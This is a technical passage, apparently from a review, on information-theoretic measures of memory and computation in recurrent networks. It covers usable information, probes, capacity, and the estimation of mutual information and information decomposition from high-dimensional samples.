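Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, reject the assumption, shared by most definitions, that each source has one fixed amount of unique information. In their account, what a source contributes depends on what the observer already knows. Redundancy is what the two sources establish as common knowledge about the target. Synergy is what the sources reveal together beyond the combination of what each reveals separately. The rest divides into contributions that depend on the order in which the observer sees the sources.

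For the AND component, their definitions give no redundancy and no synergy, whereas every definition in the table gives some synergy. The source seen first contributes 0.311 bits and the other contributes 0.5 bits. For a copy of two bits, each source contributes 1 bit in either order, so their definitions avoid the false synergy that MMI gives for copying. They also give no synergy for the recoded state as a whole.

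Van Santen and colleagues suggest separating claims by how much they assume. Some claims follow from the mutual informations alone, so they hold under every non-negative definition. For example, the AND component has at least 0.189 bits of synergy, and the XOR component has 1 bit. Other claims, such as that the AND component has exactly 0.5 bits, hold only under a chosen definition. For the whole state, raw or recoded, the possible synergy ranges from 0 to 1 bit, so the claim that synergy is present does not hold under every definition. Claims about mechanism, such as whether two sources act jointly on a target, need assumptions from outside the probability distribution.

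## Can any measure detect a transformation that loses no information?

A measure can detect a transformation that loses no information if it limits which decoders may read the state. Past and future information are defined without such a limit, so they are the same for the raw state and the recoded one. A measure that allows only linear decoders can distinguish the two, because a linear decoder can extract y_t, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the last two inputs, only from the recoded state. The result then depends on the choice of decoders as well as on the state.

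### Usable information

Xu and colleagues start from a predictive family V, the set of decoders an observer may use. Each decoder takes a state and returns a probability for every value of the target Y. If a decoder in the family returns certain probabilities for one state, the family must also include a decoder that returns those same probabilities for every state. This lets the observer ignore the state, so seeing it can never make the best available prediction worse.

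The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that decoders in the family can reach:

H_V(Y|S) = min over f in V of the average of −log2 f[S](Y).

H_V(Y) is the same minimum for decoders that receive no state. Usable information, also called V-information, is the difference:

I_V(S → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|S).

If V contains every possible decoder, this equals mutual information. If the decoders predict a Gaussian with a fixed variance and a mean that is linear in the state, it is proportional to the variance that linear regression explains. The memory function is therefore the same kind of measure, since it scores linear reconstructions of past inputs.

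In the running example, with the bits written as −1 and +1, V can be logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the components into a probability. Without the state, the best guess about y_t is fifty-fifty, with a loss of 1 bit. With the recoded state, a large enough weight on the second component brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. With the raw state, the usable information is 0 bits because the best weights are zero. Neither component correlates with y_t, so a small change from zero weights doesn't reduce the loss, and because the loss is convex in the weights, a large change doesn't either.

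Computing the XOR from the raw state thus raises the usable information about y_t. This does not violate the data processing inequality, which applies to an observer who could already compute the XOR. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about dataset features, which create no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

### Probes and the readout fallacy

A probe is a small decoder that a researcher trains on recorded states to predict a chosen variable. The researcher can estimate how much information that kind of decoder can use by subtracting the probe's log loss on new data from that of the best constant guess. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several fields define representation, notes that researchers generally consider information more usable if a linear decoder can extract it than if it takes a complex nonlinear one.

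A powerful probe can do the computation itself. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use the term "readout fallacy" for the mistake of crediting that computation to the network. Even if a network only copies its inputs, a good enough decoder can extract the posterior, the probability distribution over a hidden value given the observations. The paper therefore pairs a probe for the posterior with a probe for the raw inputs. If a state holds only the posterior, the first probe should do well and the second badly.

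They applied the pair to gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) with 13 hidden units. The networks tracked a hidden value through 40 noisy observations, without being told how noisy each sequence was. They were compared with two benchmarks, one that stored the last 13 observations and one that encoded only the posterior. The trained networks estimated the hidden value accurately and partly discarded older observations, but they kept more about the inputs than the posterior benchmark did. The posterior was considerably harder to decode from them than from either benchmark. Networks with only 5 hidden units showed the same pattern. Kalburge and Lengyel conclude that the networks mostly recode their inputs. They trained the networks only to output an estimate, so the result does not show what training on the full posterior would produce.

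Testing for poor input decoding can reveal only transformations that lose information. Both the recoded and raw states would fail this test, because a nonlinear probe can recover both inputs from either state. Kalburge and Lengyel also define a weaker criterion, under which the target must be readable from a linear subspace of the state, but the state may keep other information outside that subspace. Only the recoded state meets this criterion for y_t.

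Passing the weaker test is evidence of learning only if untrained networks do worse. In one non-recurrent task, networks were trained to add two hidden values. Their codes were more linear than a copy of the inputs, but the gap between linear and nonlinear probes did not differ significantly from the gap in untrained networks.

Other controls deal with the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on arbitrary labels, which it can only memorise. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds a comparison with the inputs, because a deterministic network's states cannot contain any information the inputs lack. In the running example, logistic regression gets 0 bits about y_t from the last two inputs and 1 bit from the recoded state, so the network must have computed the XOR. A probe that can compute XOR gets 1 bit from both, so it cannot show whether the network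 computed it.

### Capacity over a complete set of functions

A probe tests one target at a time. Information processing capacity, which Dambre et al. proposed in 2012, tests a complete set. The researcher drives the network with independent random inputs, records N state variables, and fits the best linear readout for a function z of past inputs. The capacity for z is

C[z] = 1 − (lowest mean squared error) / (mean of z²).

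It is 1 for perfect reproduction and 0 if the readout does no better than always answering zero.

The target functions must be orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two has mean zero. For fair bits written as −1 and +1, products of distinct inputs, such as x_t, x_(t-1) and x_t x_(t-1), form such a set. Targets that are a single past input count as memory, and their capacities add up to the memory capacity. Nonlinear targets count as computation because a linear readout cannot supply the nonlinearity.

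The capacities add up to at most N. We can replace the state variables with N uncorrelated combinations of them, and scale both the combinations and the targets to a mean square of 1, without changing what a linear readout can reproduce. The capacity for a target is then the sum of the squares of its average products with the N combinations. Because the targets are orthogonal, these squares add up to at most 1 over all the targets for each combination, so the total over N combinations is at most N. The total reaches N if the state variables are linearly independent and the influence of old inputs fades.

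The product of the last two inputs is their XOR, up to a change of sign, so the running example gives the following capacities.

| Target | Raw state | Recoded state |
|---|---|---|
| x_t | 1 | 1 |
| x_(t-1) | 1 | 0 |
| x_t x_(t-1) | 0 | 1 |
| All others | 0 | 0 |
| Memory + computation | 2 + 0 | 1 + 1 |

Partial information decomposition also distinguished these networks, but only for a particular choice of components. Capacity is less sensitive to that choice. A network that stored x_t + y_t and x_t − y_t would still score 1 + 1, because a linear readout can undo the mixing.

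However, capacity does not measure how much information a state holds. A state with three components, x_(t-1), x_t and y_t, holds the same 2 bits as the raw state but has a capacity of 2 + 1. The single number x_t + x_(t-1)/2 also determines both bits, but its total capacity is 1, with 0.8 for the newer input and 0.2 for the older.

Treating linear functions as memory is also a convention. The number of ones in a window is a sum of inputs, and the best estimate of a hidden value in a linear Gaussian system with known noise levels is a weighted sum of observations. Both count entirely as memory, even though a network has to compute them. Any nonlinear function counts as computation, even if it is useful for no task. An untrained random network can reach the same total capacity of N as a trained one, so only the distribution of capacity across functions can reflect what a network has learned.

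*Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dobson and Ragni, 2026) derives a related limit without fitting readouts. It uses the rank of the matrix of the state's sensitivities to every past input. This rank is the number of independent input directions that affect the state, so it cannot exceed the state's dimension. In standard networks with 200 units, the effective number of these directions was often much lower. The rank cannot detect a lossless transformation, because any smooth recoding with a smooth inverse leaves it unchanged.

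### Memory against nonlinearity

If total capacity is at its limit, a network can gain capacity for nonlinear functions only by losing linear memory. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* notes that the limit also forces a trade-off within memory, between recalling inputs accurately and recalling them for long.

Schulte to Brinke, Dick and colleagues (2023), in *A refined information processing capacity metric allows an in-depth analysis of memory*, measured the trade-off in an echo state network, a recurrent network with random, untrained internal weights and a trained linear readout. It had 50 units and the update

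h_t = tanh(ρ W h_(t-1) + ι v x_t),

where ρ scales the feedback and ι scales the input. For ρ below 1, the total capacity stayed close to 50 at every input scale. With small inputs, the units operated in the nearly straight part of the tanh curve, and almost all the capacity was linear and extended over long delays. Larger inputs pushed the units into the curved part, which moved capacity to higher-degree functions and shorter delays.

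Task performance followed the same pattern. At ρ = 0.9, accuracy on an XOR task rose with the input scale until it was nearly perfect. In a task of identifying which of ten input streams had been active some steps earlier, performance improved with the longest delay at which the network had any capacity. The network could not classify as far back as that delay, partly because capacity at the longest delays is tiny.

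The XOR result also shows how much a network's capacity depends on the form of its inputs. Without an offset, a tanh network driven by inputs symmetric around zero has capacity only for functions of odd degree. XOR on bits written as −1 and +1 has degree two, so no linear readout of this network could solve it. The task must have presented its bits differently, and the capacity profile for symmetric inputs would not have predicted the network's success.

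Recent measurements in physical systems show that the trade-off between memory and nonlinearity need not be one for one. *Memory-Nonlinearity Trade-off across Quantum Reservoir Computing Frameworks* (2026) studies quantum systems used in place of the random network. Measuring such a system disturbs it. A moderate disturbance reduced linear and quadratic capacity but raised capacity at higher degrees by more, so total capacity rose from 82.7 to 87.7. A strong disturbance destroyed all memory. *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) examines the change from linear to nonlinear processing as the number of units approaches infinity, and distinguishes it from the better-known transition from order to chaos.

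A reported split also depends on which functions the researchers tested. *Fading Memory and Nonlinear Dynamics in a Microring Resonator Network* (2026) gives a linear capacity of about 2.5 and a quadratic capacity of about 0.14 for an optical network with six outputs. Each target was a function of one delayed input, so the test would have missed XOR, which combines two inputs.

### What the inputs have to be like

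The limit of N assumes independent inputs. If the stream repeats one fair bit forever, a state that stores only the latest input can reproduce every earlier one, so the capacities of a single variable would sum to infinity over all delays. Orthogonal targets still exist for correlated inputs, but constructing them is often impractical. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020), in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks*, instead derive limits that depend on the correlations in the stream. They also define a forecasting capacity, which measures how well a readout of the state predicts later inputs. It is the counterpart of future information for a restricted decoder.

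Even when inputs are independent, memory capacity can depend on their scale. *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2025) considers random networks whose units respond linearly to small signals and saturate at −1 or +1 for large ones. The inputs are random signs multiplied by a constant. If the constant is small enough, the network behaves linearly and has the maximum memory capacity, N, but if it is large enough, the same network has a capacity of 1.

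At large scales, each new input overrides the feedback, so the state can take only two values, one for each sign of the input. All N variables are then copies of the latest input, some with the sign reversed. The total capacity is therefore also 1, so the loss at these scales is not a trade of memory for computation.

As Ballarin and colleagues argue, memory capacity cannot rank network designs in general, because the ranking could change with the input scale. They conclude that it has no practical value, but it can still compare states under one specified stream, and past information depends on the stream in the same way. Memory capacity has a different problem for linear networks, because almost every random one reaches the maximum. *Memory of recurrent networks* (2023) attributes many published lower values to numerical errors.

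If an encoder transforms the inputs before they reach the network, the capacity profile also includes the encoder's nonlinearity. Schulte to Brinke and colleagues provide a correction that gives a lower bound on the network's own contribution. Noise reduces the measured total because it is an extra input, and functions that involve it take up capacity that the test does not count.

### Limiting the observer's time

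Another approach limits how long a decoder may run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider all programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T. They select the program P that minimises

|P| + average of log2 1/P(X),

which is the program's length in bits plus the length of the data when encoded with it. The length of the selected program is the epiplexity, the structure an observer with that much time can learn. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this observer.

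A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed of k bits into n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. The Shannon entropy of the output is still k bits, but for an observer limited to efficient programs, the time-bounded entropy is almost n bits and the epiplexity stays nearly constant. The generator's deterministic computation therefore increases the apparent randomness but adds little structure that this observer can learn.

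This approach detects a lossless transformation if reversing it takes longer than the observer has, but reversing an XOR takes far too little time. Finzi and colleagues also define conditional versions, which could take a network's recorded states as given and its answers as the data. An efficient program can copy y_t from the recoded state or compute it from the raw state, so the remaining entropy would be about zero in both cases. The epiplexities would differ by at most the few bits of code needed for an XOR, however long the recording. Restricting the observer to linear models instead of limiting its time would restore the difference, but the researcher would again have to choose a decoder family. Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to compare datasets, not recurrent states.

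### Is the network's own next layer the right decoder?

The main objection to these measures is that a different decoder family can change the result or reverse it. The table shows the usable information about y_t, in bits, in the running example.

| Decoder family | Raw state | Recoded state |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guesses | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 1 |
| Sees only whether the two components match | 1 | 0 |
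| Logistic regression with the XOR of the components added | 1 | 1 |
| Any decoder | 1 | 1 |

Even a small difference between linear decoders can change the measured memory capacity. In *Memory Uncertainty Relation and Harmonic Memory in Random Recurrent Networks*, Haruna and Nakajima (2026) study a linear readout that ignores directions in which the state varies too little. One of their networks passes each input along a chain of 800 directions and reduces its variance by 10% at every step. Without noise, an unrestricted linear readout recovers all 800 stored inputs, but a readout that ignores variances below 0.1 recovers only 22. If noise with a variance of 0.011 is added in every direction at each step, their formulas give both readouts a capacity of about 24. The unrestricted readout's capacity falls from 800, while the restricted readout's rises from 22 because the noise brings the variance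 in every direction above the threshold.

A common reply is that the decoder of interest is the network's own next layer. Kalburge and Lengyel similarly justify probing as a way to find information that downstream neurons can use efficiently, although they deliberately used nonlinear probes much more powerful than a single layer and left the effect of probe size to future work. The reply works well for the current output. If a network's output layer is linear, linearly usable information is what that layer could extract with suitable weights.

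The choice of decoder family depends on when the network will use the information, because a recurrent state is also an input to the next update. In a tanh network, each unit of the new state applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum, and a linear readout of several such units can compute an XOR. The raw state may therefore have no usable information about y_t for the output at step t but 1 bit for the output at step t+1. Each later update adds another nonlinear layer between the state and the output.

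Usable information also measures how well the best decoder in a family performs, but the network's own decoder may be worse. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that each have 1 bit of usable information, although one always classifies correctly and the other is wrong half the time. Restricting the family to a system's actual decoder and constant guesses would avoid this mismatch.

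That restriction is too strict for comparing the raw and recoded networks. Each network's own readout produces y_t without error, so both states score 1 bit, which confirms only that both networks give the right answer. Logistic regression, applied to both states, is better at locating the computation. The raw state scores 0 and the recoded state scores 1, which shows that the raw network computes the XOR in its readout, while the recoded network has computed it by the time it forms the state.

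## How can these quantities be estimated for a state with hundreds of dimensions?

Past and future information are averages over a probability distribution, but an experiment provides only samples, perhaps 10,000 recorded states with hundreds of components each, along with the inputs before and after them. General-purpose estimators become unreliable when the true amount of information is large. Researchers also have to decide how precisely to read the state, because a deterministic state with continuous values can hold unlimited information about the past.

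### The noise sets the past information

Suppose past inputs fully determine a unit's activation, which has a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1. If a researcher reads the activation with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the reading holds

½ log2(1 + 1/σ²)

bits about the past. This is about 3.3 bits for σ = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for σ = 0.01. For a state of 256 independent units, the totals are about 850 and 1,700 bits, although the network is the same in both cases. Each further tenfold cut in the noise adds another 850 bits.

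Future information cannot grow in this way, because it cannot exceed the stream's predictive information. That limit is 1.20 bits for the Gaussian stream whose successive values have a correlation of 0.9. If the network received this stream, at most 0.14% of its past information would be predictive at the higher noise level, and at most 0.07% at the lower one. A researcher can make the predictive fraction as small as they like by reading the state more precisely. A claim that a network wastes 99.9% of its memory may therefore reflect only the choice of noise level.

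Rounding has the same problem and gives different figures. Rounding the activation to the nearest 0.1 leaves about 5.4 bits, and rounding to the nearest 0.01 leaves about 8.7. The computer's own precision sets only a very loose limit, since 256 numbers of 32 bits each can hold up to 8,192 bits. Discrete inputs help only partly, because the state holds at most T bits about the past after T fair input bits, but this limit rises with every new input.

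The scale of the activations also matters. In a network of linear units, multiplying every activation by ten and adjusting the input and output weights to match leaves all outputs unchanged, but noise of 0.1 then has the same effect as noise of 0.01 had before. Reversibly recoding the exact state preserves mutual information, but not necessarily when the same fixed noise is added to each version. A noise level is therefore hard to interpret without the spread of the activations. Tanh units partly avoid this problem because they stay between −1 and +1. Their variance cannot exceed 1, so each holds at most 3.3 bits at σ = 0.1.

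Independent units are an extreme case. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and I the identity matrix, the past information of the noisy state is at most

½ log2 det(I + Σ/σ²),

with equality when the activations are jointly Gaussian. If all 256 units copied one signal, the total at σ = 0.1 would be 7.3 bits instead of 850.

Where the noise enters also matters. Dong and colleagues add it to the state on its way to the output, and the next update uses the exact state. Their measure of past information therefore covers what the output layer can read, and the recurrence may carry more. This arrangement is practical because the noisy state, given the past, follows a Gaussian with a known centre. If the noise fed back into the network, that centre would depend on all the earlier noise.

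### Counting and nearest neighbours

The simplest estimator divides each variable's range into bins, counts the samples in each bin and inserts the frequencies into the formula for mutual information. This plug-in estimate tends to be too high, because chance unevenness in the counts looks like dependence. For two independent variables with m and n bins, the average excess is about

(m − 1)(n − 1) / (2N ln 2)

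bits, provided that the N samples put several in each cell. With ten bins each, two unrelated variables would appear to share 0.058 bits in a sample of 1,000.

A state with 256 independent units has 2^256 cells even with two bins per unit, so each of 10,000 recorded states will almost certainly fall in a different cell. Long stretches of varied input will almost certainly all differ too. The estimated entropies of the state, the past and the future, and their joint entropies, are then all log2 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. The plug-in formula therefore gives 13.3 bits of information about the past and 13.3 bits about the future, so the memory appears to be entirely predictive. Shuffling the futures among the states would give the same result.

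The estimator of Kraskov et al., usually called KSG, replaces fixed bins with distances between samples. For each sample, the researcher finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distances in A and in B. They then count how many samples lie within that distance in A alone, n_A, and in B alone, n_B. The estimate is

[ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of (ψ(n_A + 1) + ψ(n_B + 1))] / ln 2

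bits, where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If A and B are strongly related, samples that are close in A are also close in B, so the counts stay small and the estimate is high.

The KSG estimator adapts to the density of the data, but neighbours in hundreds of dimensions are usually far away. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) explains that the number of samples traditional methods need grows exponentially with the combined dimension of the two variables, and that these methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions.

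### Lower bounds from a model of the future

A model q that predicts the future from the state gives a lower bound:

I(state; future) ≥ H(future) + average of log2 q(future | state).

The shortfall is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true forecast from the state and the model's forecast. If a recurrent network predicts its inputs, its output layer can serve as the model.

The bound requires the entropy of the future, which researchers know for some artificial streams but not for real data. They could fit a second model that predicts the future without the state, and use its log loss in place of H(future). But that loss is usually higher than the entropy, so the estimate may exceed the true information. In the stream without double zeros, a second model that treated each input as a fair toss would have a loss of 1 bit, while the entropy is 0.918 bits. If the forecasts from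 the state were correct, subtracting their loss from 1 bit would give an estimate of 0.333 bits, although the state holds only 0.252.

### Critics that compare pairs

Other methods train a network, called a critic, to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. The critic gives each pair a score T(a, b). MINE (mutual information neural estimation) uses the bound

I(A;B) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − log2(average of 2^T over shuffled pairs).

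The best possible critic scores each pair by the log of the ratio between its probability as a real pair and its probability as a shuffled one. With this critic, the bound equals the mutual information.

With a finite sample, the estimate of the second average can be badly wrong, because the average may depend on very rare pairs. Suppose A has 2^20 equally likely values and B copies it, so their true mutual information is 20 bits. A critic gives matching pairs a score of c and all others a score of 0. Only about one shuffled pair in a million matches, so a sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs usually contains no match. The second term is then zero and the estimate is c, which training can raise without limit. With the exact average, the bound would never exceed 20 bits. MINE's estimates from samples are therefore not strict lower bounds, and they vary widely between runs. A variant called SMILE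 clips the scores in the second term, which reduces the variance but adds bias.

InfoNCE gives the critic a multiple-choice problem. In a batch of K real pairs, it must match each a_i with its partner b_i among all K candidates. The estimate is the average over i of

log2 [ 2^T(a_i, b_i) / ((1/K) Σ_j 2^T(a_i, b_j)) ].

This estimate can be at most log2 K. The sum over j includes the term for the correct partner, so the sum is at least 2^T(a_i, b_i) and the fraction is at most K. With a batch of 4,096 pairs, the estimate cannot exceed 12 bits. Reaching 850 bits would require a batch of about 10^256 pairs.

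Every critic can also memorise its training pairs, which makes the estimate on those pairs too high. For a critic fixed in advance, the InfoNCE estimate on fresh pairs is on average a lower bound on the mutual information.

An underpowered critic causes a different error. If its scores cannot express an exclusive-or (XOR), the estimated information about y_t will be lower for the raw state than for the recoded one, although both hold exactly 1 bit. The estimate is then of the information usable by the critic's family of functions, even if the researcher calls it mutual information.

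### When the noise is known

Past information has an advantage over future information here. If the researcher adds Gaussian noise to the state, they know the probability density of any noisy state z given the past, so they don't need to train a critic. Dong and colleagues use a pair of bounds of this kind. The lower one is the average over a batch of

log2 [ p(z_i | past_i) / ((1/K) Σ_j p(z_i | past_j)) ].

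The upper bound leaves out the state's own history, summing over j ≠ i and dividing by K − 1. This average estimates the overall probability density of z_i. Including the state's own history makes the estimate too high on average, while leaving it out makes the estimate's logarithm too low on average.

The lower bound has the same ceiling of log2 K as InfoNCE. The upper bound can be extremely loose. For 256 independent units with noise of 0.1, no other history in a batch of 4,096 is likely to have produced a state near z_i, so the estimated density at z_i is almost zero. The lower bound is then 12 bits and the upper bound is more than 20,000 bits, while the true value is about 850 bits.

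The two bounds meet only if the noise is strong enough for several histories to produce similar states. Reducing the same 256 units to 10 bits in total would require noise with a standard deviation about 4.2 times that of the signal. Correlated units need less noise, but in a large state the bounds are often tight only for a much noisier version of the state than the one the network uses.

### What a sample can certify

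McAllester and Stratos proved that, whichever estimator is used, a lower bound on mutual information computed from N samples cannot exceed order log N if it holds with high confidence for every distribution (as stated in Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*).

For example, suppose 10,000 recorded states are all different, and a researcher wants a lower bound on their entropy. The states could have come from a continuous distribution, but they could also have come from 10^10 equally likely values, which have an entropy of 33.2 bits. A sample of 10,000 from those values would contain no repeats 99.5% of the time, so any method that gives a bound above 33.2 bits whenever all the states differ would be wrong for 99.5% of such samples. Certifying 850 bits in this way would take more than 10^120 samples.

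Assumptions about the distribution can remove the limit. If the state is jointly Gaussian, a few thousand samples may be enough to estimate its covariance matrix, and the formula above then gives all 850 bits, but this result depends entirely on the Gaussian assumption.

Even the Gaussian formula becomes unstable when the mutual information is high. For two scalar variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log2(1 − ρ²). An error of 0.00001 in the correlation changes the result by less than 0.0001 bits at ρ = 0.9, but by about 0.07 bits at ρ = 0.9999. Foresti and colleagues calculate that a correlation one millionth below 1, roughly the resolution of single-precision arithmetic, corresponds to 6.56 nats, or about 9.5 bits. They saw estimates level off near that value even in simple tests.

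### Subtraction and truncation

Non-predictive information is the information a state holds about the past minus the information it holds about the future. If both estimates are lower bounds, their difference can be higher or lower than the true value. Suppose a state holds 5 bits about the past and 4 about the future, so 1 bit is non-predictive. Estimates of 4.9 and 2 bits would both be correct lower bounds, but their difference would be 2.9 bits. If the true values were 20 and 4 bits, estimates capped at 12 bits might give 12 and 3.9, and the difference would be 8.1 bits instead of 16.

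Subtracting a lower bound on future information from an upper bound on past information gives an upper bound on non-predictive information. A lower bound is a lower bound on past information minus an upper bound on future information, such as a known value for the stream's predictive information. In the Gaussian stream, where the upper bound on future information is 1.20 bits, a state that holds at least 3 bits about the past must hold at least 1.8 non-predictive bits, however well it predicts.

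The same errors shift a network's point on the information plane. Underestimating future information lowers the point to a height where the frontier requires less memory, so the network looks less efficient than it is. Underestimating past information moves the point left, which makes the network look more efficient than it is and can even put the point above the frontier, where no state can be.

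Researchers also have to cut the past and future to finite windows. Dong and colleagues give their critics 18 steps of each. Shortening a window can only lower the state's measured information about the past or future, so both totals are again underestimates. Short windows can miss most of the predictive information, as in the Even Process, where ones occur only in runs of even length.

The identity behind the split can also fail when the past is cut off. In the stream that repeats two random bits forever, suppose the state holds x_(t-1) and each window contains one input. The state has no information about x_t, the only input in the past window, but it determines x_(t+1), which equals x_(t-1). Subtracting 1 bit of future information from 0 bits of past information gives −1 bit of non-predictive information. The bounds for known noise avoid this error if the researcher computes p(z | past)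 from the network's full history. Longer windows reduce the error for the other estimators, but they also add dimensions.

### What the benchmarks found

Foresti and colleagues tested estimators on data with known mutual information. The data came from simple distributions, sometimes distorted by reversible transformations that leave the information unchanged, and from pairs of real images that shared only a chosen property, such as the digit they showed. The study compared nearest-neighbour methods, critics and MINDE, which estimates mutual information from how much one variable helps a network remove noise from the other. No method was best in every test. KSG and a similar method outperformed the critics in low dimensions, while MINDE performed best when both the dimensions and the information were high.

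The table gives the errors, converted to bits, for image pairs that shared one of ten classes, so the true value was 3.3 bits.

| Estimator | Raw digit images (784 pixels) | Image features (16 dimensions) | Image features (512 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Too slow | 0.00 | Too slow |
| MINE | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | Too slow | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MINDE | 0.74 | 0.17 | Unstable |

The features came from a network that had already compressed colour photographs. The critics were almost exact on these features, although they had failed on uncompressed photographs of this kind, and Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing data first even for neural estimators. If a recurrent state is compressed first, the result describes the compressed state, which may lack some of the information in the original. In the benchmark, the shared information was only the class, so features that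 kept the class lost nothing relevant. But nobody knows in advance which features of a trained network's state carry its information about the past.

Another test shows how much estimates can depend on how the variables are encoded. With 64 dimensions and 100,000 samples, the true information was 185 bits (128 nats). MINDE estimated about 144 bits when the variables were Gaussian, but about 72 bits after a reversible transformation gave each component a uniform distribution. The transformation did not change the true information, so a researcher comparing two networks in this way could mistake a difference in the distributions of their activations for a difference in memory.

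Estimation works better when the data have a simple hidden structure. The number of samples needed depends less on the size of the vectors than on the number of dimensions in which they are related. Abdelaleem and colleagues started from ten pairs of related hidden variables that shared 4 bits in total, and used fixed random networks to turn each side into a 500-dimensional vector. With only 256 samples, their estimate came close to 4 bits. When they spread the same 4 bits over 100 or 500 pairs, about 100,000 samples were not enough. In a Gaussian version of the problem, the number of samples needed just to detect a dependence grows with the square of the number of hidden dimensions, divided by the total information.

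This often makes information about the future easier to estimate than information about the past. A state may hold only a few bits about the future, concerning two or three quantities such as the position and velocity of a moving object. When noise is low, its information about the past can be hundreds of bits spread over hundreds of directions.

InfoNCE and SMILE gave inaccurate estimates when mutual information was high, even with ten hidden dimensions. When the true value was 8 bits, InfoNCE with batches of 128 stayed near its ceiling of 7 bits, and SMILE overestimated by more as the sample grew. A version of SMILE that adds noise to the critic's internal summaries and penalises detail in them remained accurate.

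In the procedure that Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend, the researcher stops training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, but takes the estimate on the training data at that point. The researcher then divides the data into γ separate subsets of equal size, for each γ from 1 to 10, and averages the estimates for each γ. If the averages lie on a straight line, extending it to γ = 0 gives the value for unlimited data. For example, an estimate of 3.6 bits from all the data and an average of 3.2 bits from the two halves would extrapolate to 4.0 bits. If the line remains clearly curved after the smallest subsets are dropped, the researcher reports a failure. On 16,384 pairs of noisy digit images, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.3.

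Reporting the training value conflicts with the usual practice for lower bounds. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the held-out value is too low on average, and that the training value was closer to the truth in their tests. They assume that the trained critic is close to the best possible one. The held-out value is safer for claiming that a state holds at least a certain amount of information, because it remains a lower bound even when the critic is poor. The extrapolated training value is a better estimate of the amount itself, but only if the same procedure has worked on similar data where the answer is known.

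### Estimating a partial information decomposition

With two sources, the synergy in a partial information decomposition (PID) is

S = I(A,B;T) − I(A;T) − I(B;T) + R.

Errors in all four terms affect the synergy estimate. Riedl and Rosas warn that the errors compound because synergy is a residual of large estimated quantities, and that plug-in estimates inflate it. The joint term has the most dimensions and usually the largest bias. Suppose that A, B and T are unrelated variables with ten values each, and a researcher has 10,000 samples. The formula for plug-in bias implies that A and B will each appear to provide about 0.006 bits about T, and the pair about 0.064 bits. Under the minimum-mutual-information (MMI) rule, synergy is the joint information minus the larger of the two single-source values, so the estimated synergy is about 0.06 bits even though the variables are unrelated.

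InfoNCE can produce the opposite error, because the joint term reaches the ceiling before the others. If each source provides 8 bits and the pair provides 16, the true synergy under MMI is 8 bits. With batches of 4,096, the joint estimate cannot exceed 12 bits, so the estimated synergy is at most 4 bits if the other terms are accurate.

For Gaussian variables, researchers can calculate the parts from covariances. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) describes earlier formulas as sample-efficient but limited to two sources, and derives formulas for any number. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) gives a formula for the definition of Bertschinger et al., often called BROJA. The formula replaces a slow numerical search, which makes it practical to estimate bias by repeating the calculation on many resampled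 datasets. The paper tests the method on brain scans from eight people. Shuffled data initially showed considerable false information, especially synergy, but correcting for bias left only small amounts there while the real responses kept substantial information. The paper adds that comparing brain regions would require validating the correction at the sample sizes and dimensions involved.

Gaussian formulas depend only on covariances, so they cannot detect an XOR in a recurrent state. In the running example, with bits written as −1 and +1, y_t is uncorrelated with both the old bit and the new one. The formulas therefore give zero for both the information about y_t and the synergy, but the correct synergy is 1 bit.

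They also bring back the noise problem. Suppose a unit adds an old value to a new input, both with a variance of 1, and the researcher reads the sum with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. Each source alone provides about 0.5 bits about the reading, and the two together provide 3.8, so the synergy under MMI is 3.3 bits. If the standard deviation of the noise is 0.01, the synergy is 6.6 bits. The definition of Bertschinger et al. gives the same values here. The synergy of a single addition therefore grows without limit as the noise shrinks.

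Neural estimators could in principle handle non-Gaussian states. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) explains that critics such as MINE cannot be applied directly, because its definition of partial information decomposition requires a further optimisation over probability distributions. It instead uses normalizing flows, which are trainable reversible transformations, to map the data to variables that it treats as Gaussian. The paper also reports resolving whether the best solution in that Gaussian setting is itself jointly Gaussian, which earlier work had left open. The method's accuracy still depends on how close the transformed data are to Gaussian.

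### A sound procedure

Researchers should choose the noise, the windows and the question before they train an estimator. They should report the noise level relative to the spread of the activations and repeat the measurement at several levels. If a comparison between two networks reverses when the noise changes, the result depends on the choice of noise and doesn't establish a difference between the networks. The level of noise added to the state during training, if any, is a natural choice because the network learned to function with it.

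The estimator then needs a test with a known answer and the same number of units, noise and sample size as the real data. A linear recurrent network driven by Gaussian inputs works because the covariance formula gives its past information exactly and the Gaussian bottleneck gives the frontier. Abdelaleem and colleagues send known variables through a fixed random network, which tests the estimator on a more complicated code. As a further check, a researcher can spread the raw and recoded states from the running example over 256 units, using the same reversible mixture for both, and estimate how much information each has about y_t. Both estimates should be 1 bit.

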